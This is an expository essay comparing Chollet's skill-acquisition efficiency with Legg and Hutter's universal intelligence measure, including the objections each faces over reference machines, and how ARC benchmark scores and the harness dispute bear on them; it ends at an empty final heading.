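# Two definitions of intelligence: Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency and Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

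## Legg and Hutter's definition: reward earned across all computable environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines an agent's intelligence as the reward it earns across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. Both definitions are mathematical and apply to machines as well as people.

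Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether intelligence has a single absolute scale. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could rank anything from a fly to a learning algorithm without reference to human beings. Chollet thinks that intelligence exists only relative to some range of tasks, and that for now this range has to be the human one.

The two definitions also have different aims. Legg and Hutter say theirs is not a practical test, and they compare it to the definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians call a sequence random when it has no regularity at all. No finite set of tests could confirm this, but mathematicians would gain nothing by redefining randomness as whatever passes the tests. Chollet wants a definition that guides research by letting engineers judge whether they are getting closer to flexible machines, and he does not claim that his is the "one true" definition.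 Each definition could therefore achieve its own aim. They conflict only over universality, and seeing where requires the formula.

### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then represented each part of that sentence with a mathematical symbol.

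An agent, written π, and an environment, written μ, take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of the paper's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if it is right. An agent that always guesses "one" wins half the time if the coins are fair. A better agent keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. Rewards replace the instructions a person would be given, so they work for a machine that understands no language, just as treats work for training a dog.

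The definition also needs a measure of success. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds the second is ahead, 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much later rewards count. Engineers usually settle this with a discount rate, but at a rate of 0.95 per round, rewards much more than 20 rounds away count for little, and for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that didn't depend on the choice of a rate, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Such an environment has to limit its rewards over time, for instance by halving the maximum reward each round, so the preference for early or late reward is already part of the environment.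 The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

There remains the "wide range". Legg and Hutter take all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so no one can give them all equal weight, and some must count for more. The weights come from Kolmogorov complexity, written K: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because there is hardly any shorter way to produce it than to write it out. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight. The whole definition then reads:

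Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments μ.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter conclude that the razor is part of what people already mean by intelligence. K measures how hard an environment is to describe, which need not match how hard it is to do well in. For example, an intricate world that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

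A toy case with three environments, whose shortest descriptions are 2, 3 and 10 bits long, shows how the weights behave. A specialist earns no reward in the first two and all the available reward in the third, while a generalist does fairly well in the first two and badly in the third.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 |
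| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 bits | about 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Υ** | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.275** |

The specialist performs perfectly on the hardest task on the list, but its score is less than a two-hundredth of the generalist's. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. 90% of the time, the learner takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game of chess, but it ranks higher because it picks up elementary regularities in a vast number of environments where Deep Blue can do nothing.

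AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible Υ. At each step it considers every environment that could have produced its history so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K.

### Whether a universal scale makes sense

Chollet's argument against all this rests on three premises of very unequal strength.

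Chollet starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. An algorithm therefore beats chance only if it suits the problems it will meet. Legg and Hutter had answered this argument twelve years earlier. The theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, but their weights favour environments with structure that a learner can exploit, so the theorem does not undermine Υ. Chollet also notes the assumption and adds that the tasks that matter in our universe would not fit it. Legg and Hutter allow that some broader theorem might one day limit what computable agents can score, though they knew of none.

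Chollet has evidence for his second premise, that human intelligence is specialised. People find near-optimal short routes through a small set of points on a map, seemingly by eye. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the crudest rules, which is to always go to the farthest point next. They handle shape puzzles well in two dimensions, poorly in three and not at all in four. He compares the mind to the body, because even a fit person who can run, swim and climb would die almost everywhere in the universe.

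Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made the same argument in a podcast around December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he said that people's sense of themselves as general is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which LeCun called human intelligence "quite specialized" and the term artificial general intelligence a misnomer. He later wrote a paper with researchers from Columbia University, New York University and the startup Distyl. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, it argues that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised and that people cannot see their own blind spots.

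LeCun and Chollet may well be right that human intelligence is not universal, but a universal scale can measure intelligence even if nothing reaches the top of it. Legg and Hutter suspected this about humans too. They wrote that much of the brain serves the human senses, and that a person's score might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms.

Chollet's argument depends on its remaining premise, that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective" and that human-relevant tasks are the only scope anyone can at present meaningfully assess. From this he concludes that a human frame of reference is "necessary". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives an example that supports his concern. Nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth, even though Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in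 environments that have nothing to do with driving. Since AIXI scores highest on Υ, it is fair to ask what Υ is useful for. Still, Υ does have a scope, which is all computable environments, with a definite weight on each. Legg and Hutter would say that nobody's preferences chose the weights, but whether that is true depends on a detail of the definition of K.

### The choice of reference machine

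Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program on a fixed machine, so it depends on the choice of machine. For many purposes this hardly matters, because any universal machine can run a translator for any other, and the translator adds only a constant number of bits. Similarly, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that switching machines changes the number of errors made in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant.

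Rankings of agents have no such protection. In the toy case, suppose a different machine describes the third environment in 2 bits and the first in 10. The specialist now scores 0.25 and the generalist about 0.10, so their order reverses even though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter knew this could happen. They hoped the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, but admitted that they had no elegant solution.

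Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice of universal machine can make AIXI dogmatic. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it. One can build a universal machine that gives this environment a very large share of the weight. An AIXI that uses this machine starts out convinced that departing from the policy will end all reward. It therefore follows the policy and sees no evidence against this belief, because the threatening environment and the normal one look identical until it departs. It departs only when it expects almost no reward from continuing. When the task is to predict a sequence of bits, such an agent can get stuck on a policy that is right one time in three, which is worse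 than guessing.

A pure predictor avoids the trap because it sees the next bit regardless of its guess, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

An AIXI agent built on one reference machine can have a Υ score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine defines the scale. If the agent is kept fixed and the scale is changed, its score can fall to nearly 0 while the best available score is nearly 1. For any computable policy, there is also a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the policy is to do nothing. Deep Blue is a computable policy, so it too would score near the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective" and AIXI a relative theory. This is a notable concession from Hutter, who proposed AIXI and co-wrote the definition.

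Leike and Hutter accept that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One attempt looked for the machines that other machines can most easily simulate and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another option is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. This requirement would also rule out little. A rigged machine that keeps AIXI dogmatic until its expected future reward falls below 0.01 needs at most seven extra bits to run everything the original machine runs.

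Choosing a reference machine means choosing which environments count, which is a choice of scope. This argument, which Chollet did not make, comes close to his conclusion, but it does not show that the scope has to be human. Chollet's own formalism has the same difficulty, since it also assumes a fixed universal machine.

Even a perfectly natural machine would leave open why simple environments should count for more. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Science finds both simple and complex things, such as particles and galaxies, or cells and mammals. They also point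 out that a recent defence of the razor in machine learning does not rely on the assumption that the truth is simple.

The complaint about vagueness seems misplaced, because K is exact once the machine is fixed. The other complaint is harder to answer. Some tilt is unavoidable, because weights on infinitely many environments must shrink towards zero to have a finite total. But they need not halve with every added bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify the halving on the grounds that it is rational to use Occam's razor, a claim that Dominitz and Manski dispute.

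### Two attempts at measurement

Theorems about perverse machines don't show how Υ behaves on an ordinary one. Legg and Veness (2011) investigated this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They avoided computing K by sampling programs at random. If one writes a program by drawing random bits until it ends, each extra bit halves the chance of drawing that program, so the sampling supplies the weights. Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction for randomness. Each sampled program served as an environment, giving rewards between −100 and +100, and they discarded programs that ran too long. An initial bit determined whether the sign of all rewards was reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores exactly zero.

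For most agents they drew 10,000 samples per test. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked as the authors had expected. From lowest to highest, they were the random agent, an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation by trial and error), and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. In shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn. Changing the number of symbols or the order of the outputs did not change the results qualitatively.

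That is encouraging, but the researchers made only small changes to a single machine, the first they tried, and judged success by their own prior sense of which agent was more intelligent. They acknowledged that a Lisp-like machine would favour environments built from lists, and a Prolog-like one would favour logical rules. They also wrote that the best complex machine to use would be one that resembles the real world, which strongly supports Chollet's position.

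The other attempt, *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011), gave the same test to Q-learning and to 20 students and staff of a university department. The test had seven environments, each a small network of three to nine cells. Two figures moved through the cells in a repeating pattern, one leaving rewards behind it and the other leaving penalties. The player had to work out which was which and where to go. A full test took 350 moves. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both tended to do worse as the patterns grew more complex, and Q-learning's decline was more marked.

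Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so when it tied with people, they inferred that their test was probably not general enough. The test had simplified the theory a good deal, and they had tuned Q-learning's settings on environments of the same kind. Legg and Veness objected that the environments no longer came from a universal machine, and suspected that the simple random patterns in them suited algorithms better than people. With 20 participants and so many departures from the definition, the experiment is weak evidence against Υ at most. But the tie is awkward for anyone who wants a universal scale. Legg and Hutter had allowed in 2007 that humans might not score especially high, and on that view the tie could be correct. By treating it as a sign of a flawed test, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues were already judging the scale by how well it agreed with a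 human estimate of intelligence.

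## Chollet's definition: skill gained from limited knowledge and experience

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tuned Q-learning before their experiment, so its score reflects both what it learned during the test and what the tuning had already provided. Chollet designed his definition to separate the two.

Chollet argues that experimenters can give a machine as much skill as they like, either by writing the solution into it, as IBM's engineers did with chess in Deep Blue, or by supplying so much training data that the machine has little left to work out. A high score is then no evidence that the machine could cope with something new. People take good chess as a sign of intelligence because a human player had to learn the game with a general-purpose mind, but a machine may have acquired the skill differently. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function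 and general intelligence in humans and machines*, mention a model that had learned one video game but did no better than chance on different tasks within it.

Legg and Hutter also recognized this problem. They objected to IQ tests for machines because a computer might contain only special-purpose algorithms for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies. It could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. They also noted that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened. They addressed the problem by scoring performance over all computable environments, so that preparation for a few tasks adds little, whereas Chollet measures the preparation and counts it against the score.

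### What goes into the formula

Chollet separates the intelligent system from the skill program it produces. During training, the program responds to situations in the task, and the system uses the feedback to revise the program. During evaluation, the program stays fixed, and its average score is the skill. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) quotes Chollet as saying on a podcast that intelligence is a process and skill is "the output of that process". On this view, Deep Blue is a skill program, and the intelligence behind it belonged to its engineers. Legg and Hutter make no such division. Their agent collects reward while it is still learning, so early mistakes lower its total.

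The formula uses three quantities, which Chollet expresses as shares of a solution. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill on a task, and let K(S) be its length in bits. K(S | x) is the number of further bits needed to produce S from x.

Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training:

P = [K(S) − K(S | system at the start)] / K(S)

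Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives. At each training step, the new data may reduce the number of bits still missing, given what the system already has. E is the sum of these reductions, divided by K(S). Irrelevant data and information that the system has already absorbed add nothing, but information that it received and failed to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

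Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution that the training cases do not give away. Take the simplest program that performs perfectly on those cases, together with the system's starting state:

GD = K(S | simplest training program, system at the start) / K(S)

If every road in training is dry, the simplest program that drives perfectly in training has no instructions for handling ice, so an evaluation on icy roads has a high GD. If the training cases cover everything in the evaluation, GD is zero.

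Each task then contributes:

value × skill × expected GD / (P + E)

The expectation averages over the courses of training that bring the system to the required skill. Whoever sets the scope has to choose each task's value, a number that expresses how much the task matters. A system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over all tasks in the scope.

### A worked example

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and set value and skill to 1. System A starts with 800 of those bits and learns the other 200, while system B starts with 200 and learns 800. The simplest program that fits B's training cases would still lack 600 bits of the solution, so B has to find them in clues that this program doesn't use. A third system resembles B but learns slowly and has to receive another 1,000 bits of information that it missed the first time.

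| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | at most 0.2 | at most 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow B | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

All three reach the same skill, but B scores at least three times as much as A, and even the slow version of B scores higher than A. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, A's head start can only help it on this task, because A earns reward sooner.

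One consequence of the definitions, which Chollet does not state, is that priors count against a system twice, even when they are useful. They enlarge the denominator, and they also limit the numerator, because the missing bits cannot include anything the system held at the start. GD therefore cannot exceed 1 − P. Suppose two learners reach the same skill with P + E equal to 1. One starts blank, and the other has an inborn grasp of objects and numbers that makes up half the solution. The blank learner can score up to 1, and the other at most 0.5.

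The other consequence is an upper limit on the ratio. A deterministic learner's final state depends only on its starting state and its data. If it ends with the shortest solution, its priors and experience must together have supplied all 1,000 bits, so P + E is at least about 1. GD is at most 1, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1. This limit is approximate because combining old and new information may take a few extra bits at every training step, and this slack grows with the number of steps. The limit does not apply to a learner that guesses at random and gets lucky.

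Juliani and colleagues adopt Chollet's definition and restate it as a comparison. If two agents learn a new task equally well, the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage is more intelligent. This comparison requires no arithmetic if one agent uses less of everything. If one agent has more priors and the other has more experience, comparing them requires weighing priors against experience. Chollet's formula gives a bit of each equal weight.

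Priors are easy to overlook. Juliani and colleagues note that chimpanzees can learn sign language, but much more slowly than humans, and take this to suggest that chimpanzees are less generally intelligent in this domain. But if evolution has prepared human infants for language, humans also start with larger priors, and the comparison is incomplete unless it counts that head start against them, as Chollet's formula would.

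### Where the two definitions disagree

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its replies in a huge table. Legg and Hutter accept such a machine as intelligent if its Υ is high, because they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. A big enough table of AIXI's moves could come as close as one likes to AIXI's score, because a finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight in Υ, and nearly all the reward in each arrives within a finite number of rounds.

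Chollet's example of skill without intelligence is a hashtable, which stores an answer for each input and looks it up when asked. His formula gives it a score of zero. If its makers filled it in advance, P is 1 and GD is 0. If it filled up during training, the training cases already covered the evaluation, so GD is again 0. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) likewise argues that accurate prediction cannot be what matters, because a lookup table with enough examples achieves it. Most people would probably agree with Chollet about the table, but his score does not reflect that the table could do almost anything one asked of it, which is the property Legg and Hutter set out to measure.

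It is harder to say whether a child or an adult is more intelligent, since a child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. Legg and Hutter raise this question when discussing the psychologist H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and they answer that it depends on the time allowed. Solving a hard problem immediately takes experience, but with enough time, trying a vast number of possibilities may be sufficient. They conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem permits.

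That could almost be Chollet's own definition. Both measures depend on performance and learning, so the common contrast, in which Legg and Hutter measure performance and Chollet measures learning, is misleading. Skill is a factor in Chollet's formula, and a system that never reaches the required skill gets no credit, although Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, writes that Chollet rejects performance altogether as the unit of measurement. Legg and Hutter say that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, and they describe a fast learner as "data efficient". The two measures differ because Chollet's gives less credit for skill that took more priors and experience to gain. Υ credits the adult with whatever reward decades of knowledge bring. Chollet would count that knowledge against the adult, so a child who reached the same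 skill could score higher.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers this result fatal to the definition. Studies show that children learn better than adults, so if intelligence is learning efficiency, it must decline with age, which contradicts what people mean by the word. Ordinary usage gives this objection some support, but psychologists already distinguish two senses of the word. Legg and Hutter cite Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has accumulated. An adolescent may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult but less crystallised intelligence, and Chollet is trying to define the fluid kind.

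Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. One student learns the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slows down, while another starts slowly and finishes fast. Chollet's formula adds up all the experience a system needs to reach a set level of skill, so it does not assume a constant rate of learning, as Chen believes it does. But choosing a different level can still reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter faced the same problem with early and late reward and let their environments determine the weighting, while Chollet's ranking depends on the skill level required. Chollet uses unlimited data as his example of when a score means nothing, so Chen is also wrong to claim that the definition presupposes it.

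The two definitions are fairly close in how they treat computing power. Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are unavoidable, a definition need not mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Nor would anyone call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They treat efficient use of computation as a key goal for AI research, but keep it separate from the definition of intelligence.

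Chollet also leaves computation out of his main formula, though he allows others to add it, along with time, energy and risk. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) denies that OpenAI's o3 model was a step towards AGI. o3 scored 87.5% on ARC, the puzzle test that Chollet based on his definition, but the paper attributes this score to massive trialling of predefined operations with extensive computing power. It builds on Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, and proposes that an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds with less knowledge. Chollet's main formula would not count o3's search against it unless computation were added, because a machine that tries a billion candidate programs internally uses no more experience than one that finds the answer at once.

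### Objections to the formula

The choice of reference machine is as much a problem for Chollet's definition as for Legg and Hutter's. Gurevich points out that Chollet uses ratios, whose values change when even a constant is added to the top and bottom. He gives the example of a task with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 1/100. If we switch to a language in which every program is a million bits longer, the GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1.

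The same switch changes the ranking in the worked example. The extra million bits cancel out of the numerators of P and E, which measure differences, but they dominate the numerator of GD. A and B now both score about 1,000, while the slow version of B, which used to beat A, scores about 500. The ceiling near 1 no longer applies, because it holds only on a machine whose fixed overheads are small compared with the solution.

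Gurevich accepts that one could fix a language with as little built-in information as possible, but even then no program can compute these complexities or approximate them to within a fixed error. He adds that Chollet proves no theorems about his measure, and finds the formal exercise unconvincing. Even so, he likes much of the rest of the paper and doubts that the approach depends on the mathematics. That seems right, because Chollet uses the formula mainly to work out what a good test should control for, which doesn't require calculating a score. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI without a ratio of bits, as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

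Another objection is that two people who value tasks differently can rank the same systems differently. Chollet grants that task values are subjective, so his formula cannot settle a disagreement about which tasks matter.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, traces Chollet's measure back to Legg and Hutter's and calls both "highly subjective" because they treat intelligence as a property of software. A program's success depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment, which includes the people who judge the result. Changing either can turn success into failure while the program stays the same, so Bennett thinks claims about the program alone are pointless. He would describe body, environment and goals together, and call one system more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other does and more.

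This avoids a reference machine, but Bennett's comparison does not rank two systems if each can do something the other cannot. His formal theory also works within an "abstraction layer", a finite vocabulary for describing part of the world, and he derives his upper bound on intelligence for a fixed layer. Tying the layer to a particular physical computer makes it less arbitrary than an imaginary machine. But Bennett allows any set of such descriptions to define a layer, so someone still has to choose the layer.

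A more basic doubt is whether intelligence is efficient learning at all. Gurevich suspects that the everyday notion is too broad for that, though he accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. When he asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner with a rival theory of "educability", about Chollet's model, Valiant replied, "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" Chollet does not claim to have the one true definition, so he need not show that it covers creativity or everything else people call intelligence. Valiant's question is harder to dismiss, because a measure that guides research has to correspond to something real. Chollet could answer that his corresponds to the ability to handle situations that neither a system nor its developers anticipated, but he would then need evidence that systems with high scores have more of this ability.

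Priors are perhaps the hardest quantity to measure in practice, because nobody can inspect a person or a trained neural network and determine what share of a solution it already contains. Chollet proposes that a test should state the priors it assumes and keep them close to what people are born with or learn very early, such as basic notions of objects, goals, number and space. A person and a machine can then start on roughly equal terms. But stating the knowledge a test requires does not limit the knowledge a machine already has, since developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand.

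## What the ARC tests measure and what the scores show

Chollet tried to design a test that practice would not help with. He published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) alongside his definition of intelligence. It is a set of 1,000 puzzles, most of them handmade, each with its own rule. He kept 200 of them private.

### The 2019 puzzles

Developers get 400 puzzles for training, and the other 600, including the private ones, are for evaluation. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, 3.3 on average, and usually one test. A demonstration is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output. Each grid has at most 30 cells to a side and ten colours. For the test, the solver sees only the input and has to build the output, including choosing its height and width. It gets three tries, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

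In one puzzle, every input grid contains several small shapes, some of them repeated, and the output is the shape that appears most often. The solver isn't told this rule and has to infer it from the demonstrations. That requires seeing clumps of coloured cells as objects, recognising which are copies of each other, counting the copies and noticing that the output is always the most frequent shape. If the test grid has four copies of one shape and two of another, the answer is a small grid showing only the first.

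The puzzle requires no language and no facts about the world. Chollet limited the prior knowledge ARC requires to the inborn or early-learned notions that psychologists call core knowledge. For ARC, these cover objects that persist and affect one another on contact, agents with goals, numbers up to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. He admitted that psychologists have not settled what is innate and that ARC may capture core knowledge badly.

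This design controls part of Chollet's formula. Every solver gets the same few examples of each task, and developers cannot program in the answers to puzzles they have never seen. But the score is the share of tasks solved, with no division by priors and experience, and Chollet conceded that he had not measured the generalisation difficulty of any task. ARC tests skill under conditions meant to make skill depend on intelligence, so its scores measure what he intended only while those conditions hold. One condition was that nobody should be able to produce new practice material at will.

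### How developers found ways to practise

In a 2020 ARC competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, ran a larger contest, where the top entry scored 53.5% using networks that kept training during the test. That December, o3 scored 87.5%, which Pfister and Jud attribute to massive search. The foundation was more impressed, and wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

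The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and gave the original test the name ARC-AGI-1. The new puzzles have the same format but require longer reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds for each instead of 30. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), by the end of the year a system from the startup Poetiq had scored 54% at $30.57 a task, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45% at $77.16. The winner of the foundation's 2025 contest was a fairly small model trained on synthetic puzzles. It scored 24%, but at only $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

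By then a developer could practise for ARC on a large scale. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which the developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles, checks the solutions automatically and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can yield millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that frontier models had such training, by design or by accident. It cites a test in which Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours, 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This suggests that the model was familiar with ARC data, though not with the private answers. In Chollet's formula, such practice raises priors and lowers generalisation difficulty, so a system's measured intelligence could fall while its ARC score rises.

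The same doubt applies to the latest result. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that on 4 December the foundation announced a winning score of 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winner was Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, and three other teams also passed 85%. The winning programs run offline, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the compute limit for contest entries as $50 for 120 tasks, so heavy spending during the test cannot explain the score as it might explain o3's. Heavy practice before the test could still explain it, because the limit applies only to the evaluation.

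### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet had already described a format he considered a more direct measure of intelligence as he defined it. The solver would keep requesting new examples and getting feedback until it was reliably right, and its score would depend on how much feedback it had needed. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, comes close to this proposal.

The test consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both and then get through a series of levels. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers checked that the games differed from one another, using a measure loosely related to Kolmogorov complexity. They considered two games too similar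 if a single program that could play both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it on their first attempt. To score a machine on the level, the foundation divides the baseline by the machine's number of actions and squares the result, with a cap slightly above the human level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, the formula gives 1%, though the foundation stops a machine at five times the baseline to save money.

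Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. A machine that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth gets (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%.

The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people out of ten finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

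### The 2026 scores and the dispute over harnesses

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that two newer models still scored below 1%. Scores then rose very fast.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
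| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The gap between the last two columns comes from the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could barely play these games, since it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on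 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

The foundation used a bare set-up because a harness can contain human intelligence. A team at Duke University built a harness for three of the public games, and on a variant of another game it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On yet another game, the model scored zero with or without it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write out each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. They reached 99% without changing the models' weights. However, they used a stronger model to rerun the games that had gone badly and kept the better score, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Even so, the models evidently had abilities that the official set-up did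 not bring out.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's answer that harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits, while general settings open to every customer are fair. He accepted that different companies would then use different settings, provided they report their settings and costs. By September the foundation was publishing two scores, one from its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, and one from the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter affects scores more than reasoning effort does. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% without the adapter and 98.4% with it.

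Chollet's formalism favours treating the model and its harness together as the system under test, because it defines an intelligent system as including its changing internal state. A learner that loses its reasoning after every move is a different and slower learner than one that keeps it. A harness full of advice about ARC games would also be part of the system, but the advice would count among its priors. Since nobody can measure those priors, banning such harnesses is a reasonable substitute. The standard score is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it understates what some of them can do.

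Elaborate tools may matter less as models improve. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. It had led at the halfway stage with a small open model that wrote and ran its own code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team found handmade tools made the model worse.

### Whether human-level scores mean human-level intelligence

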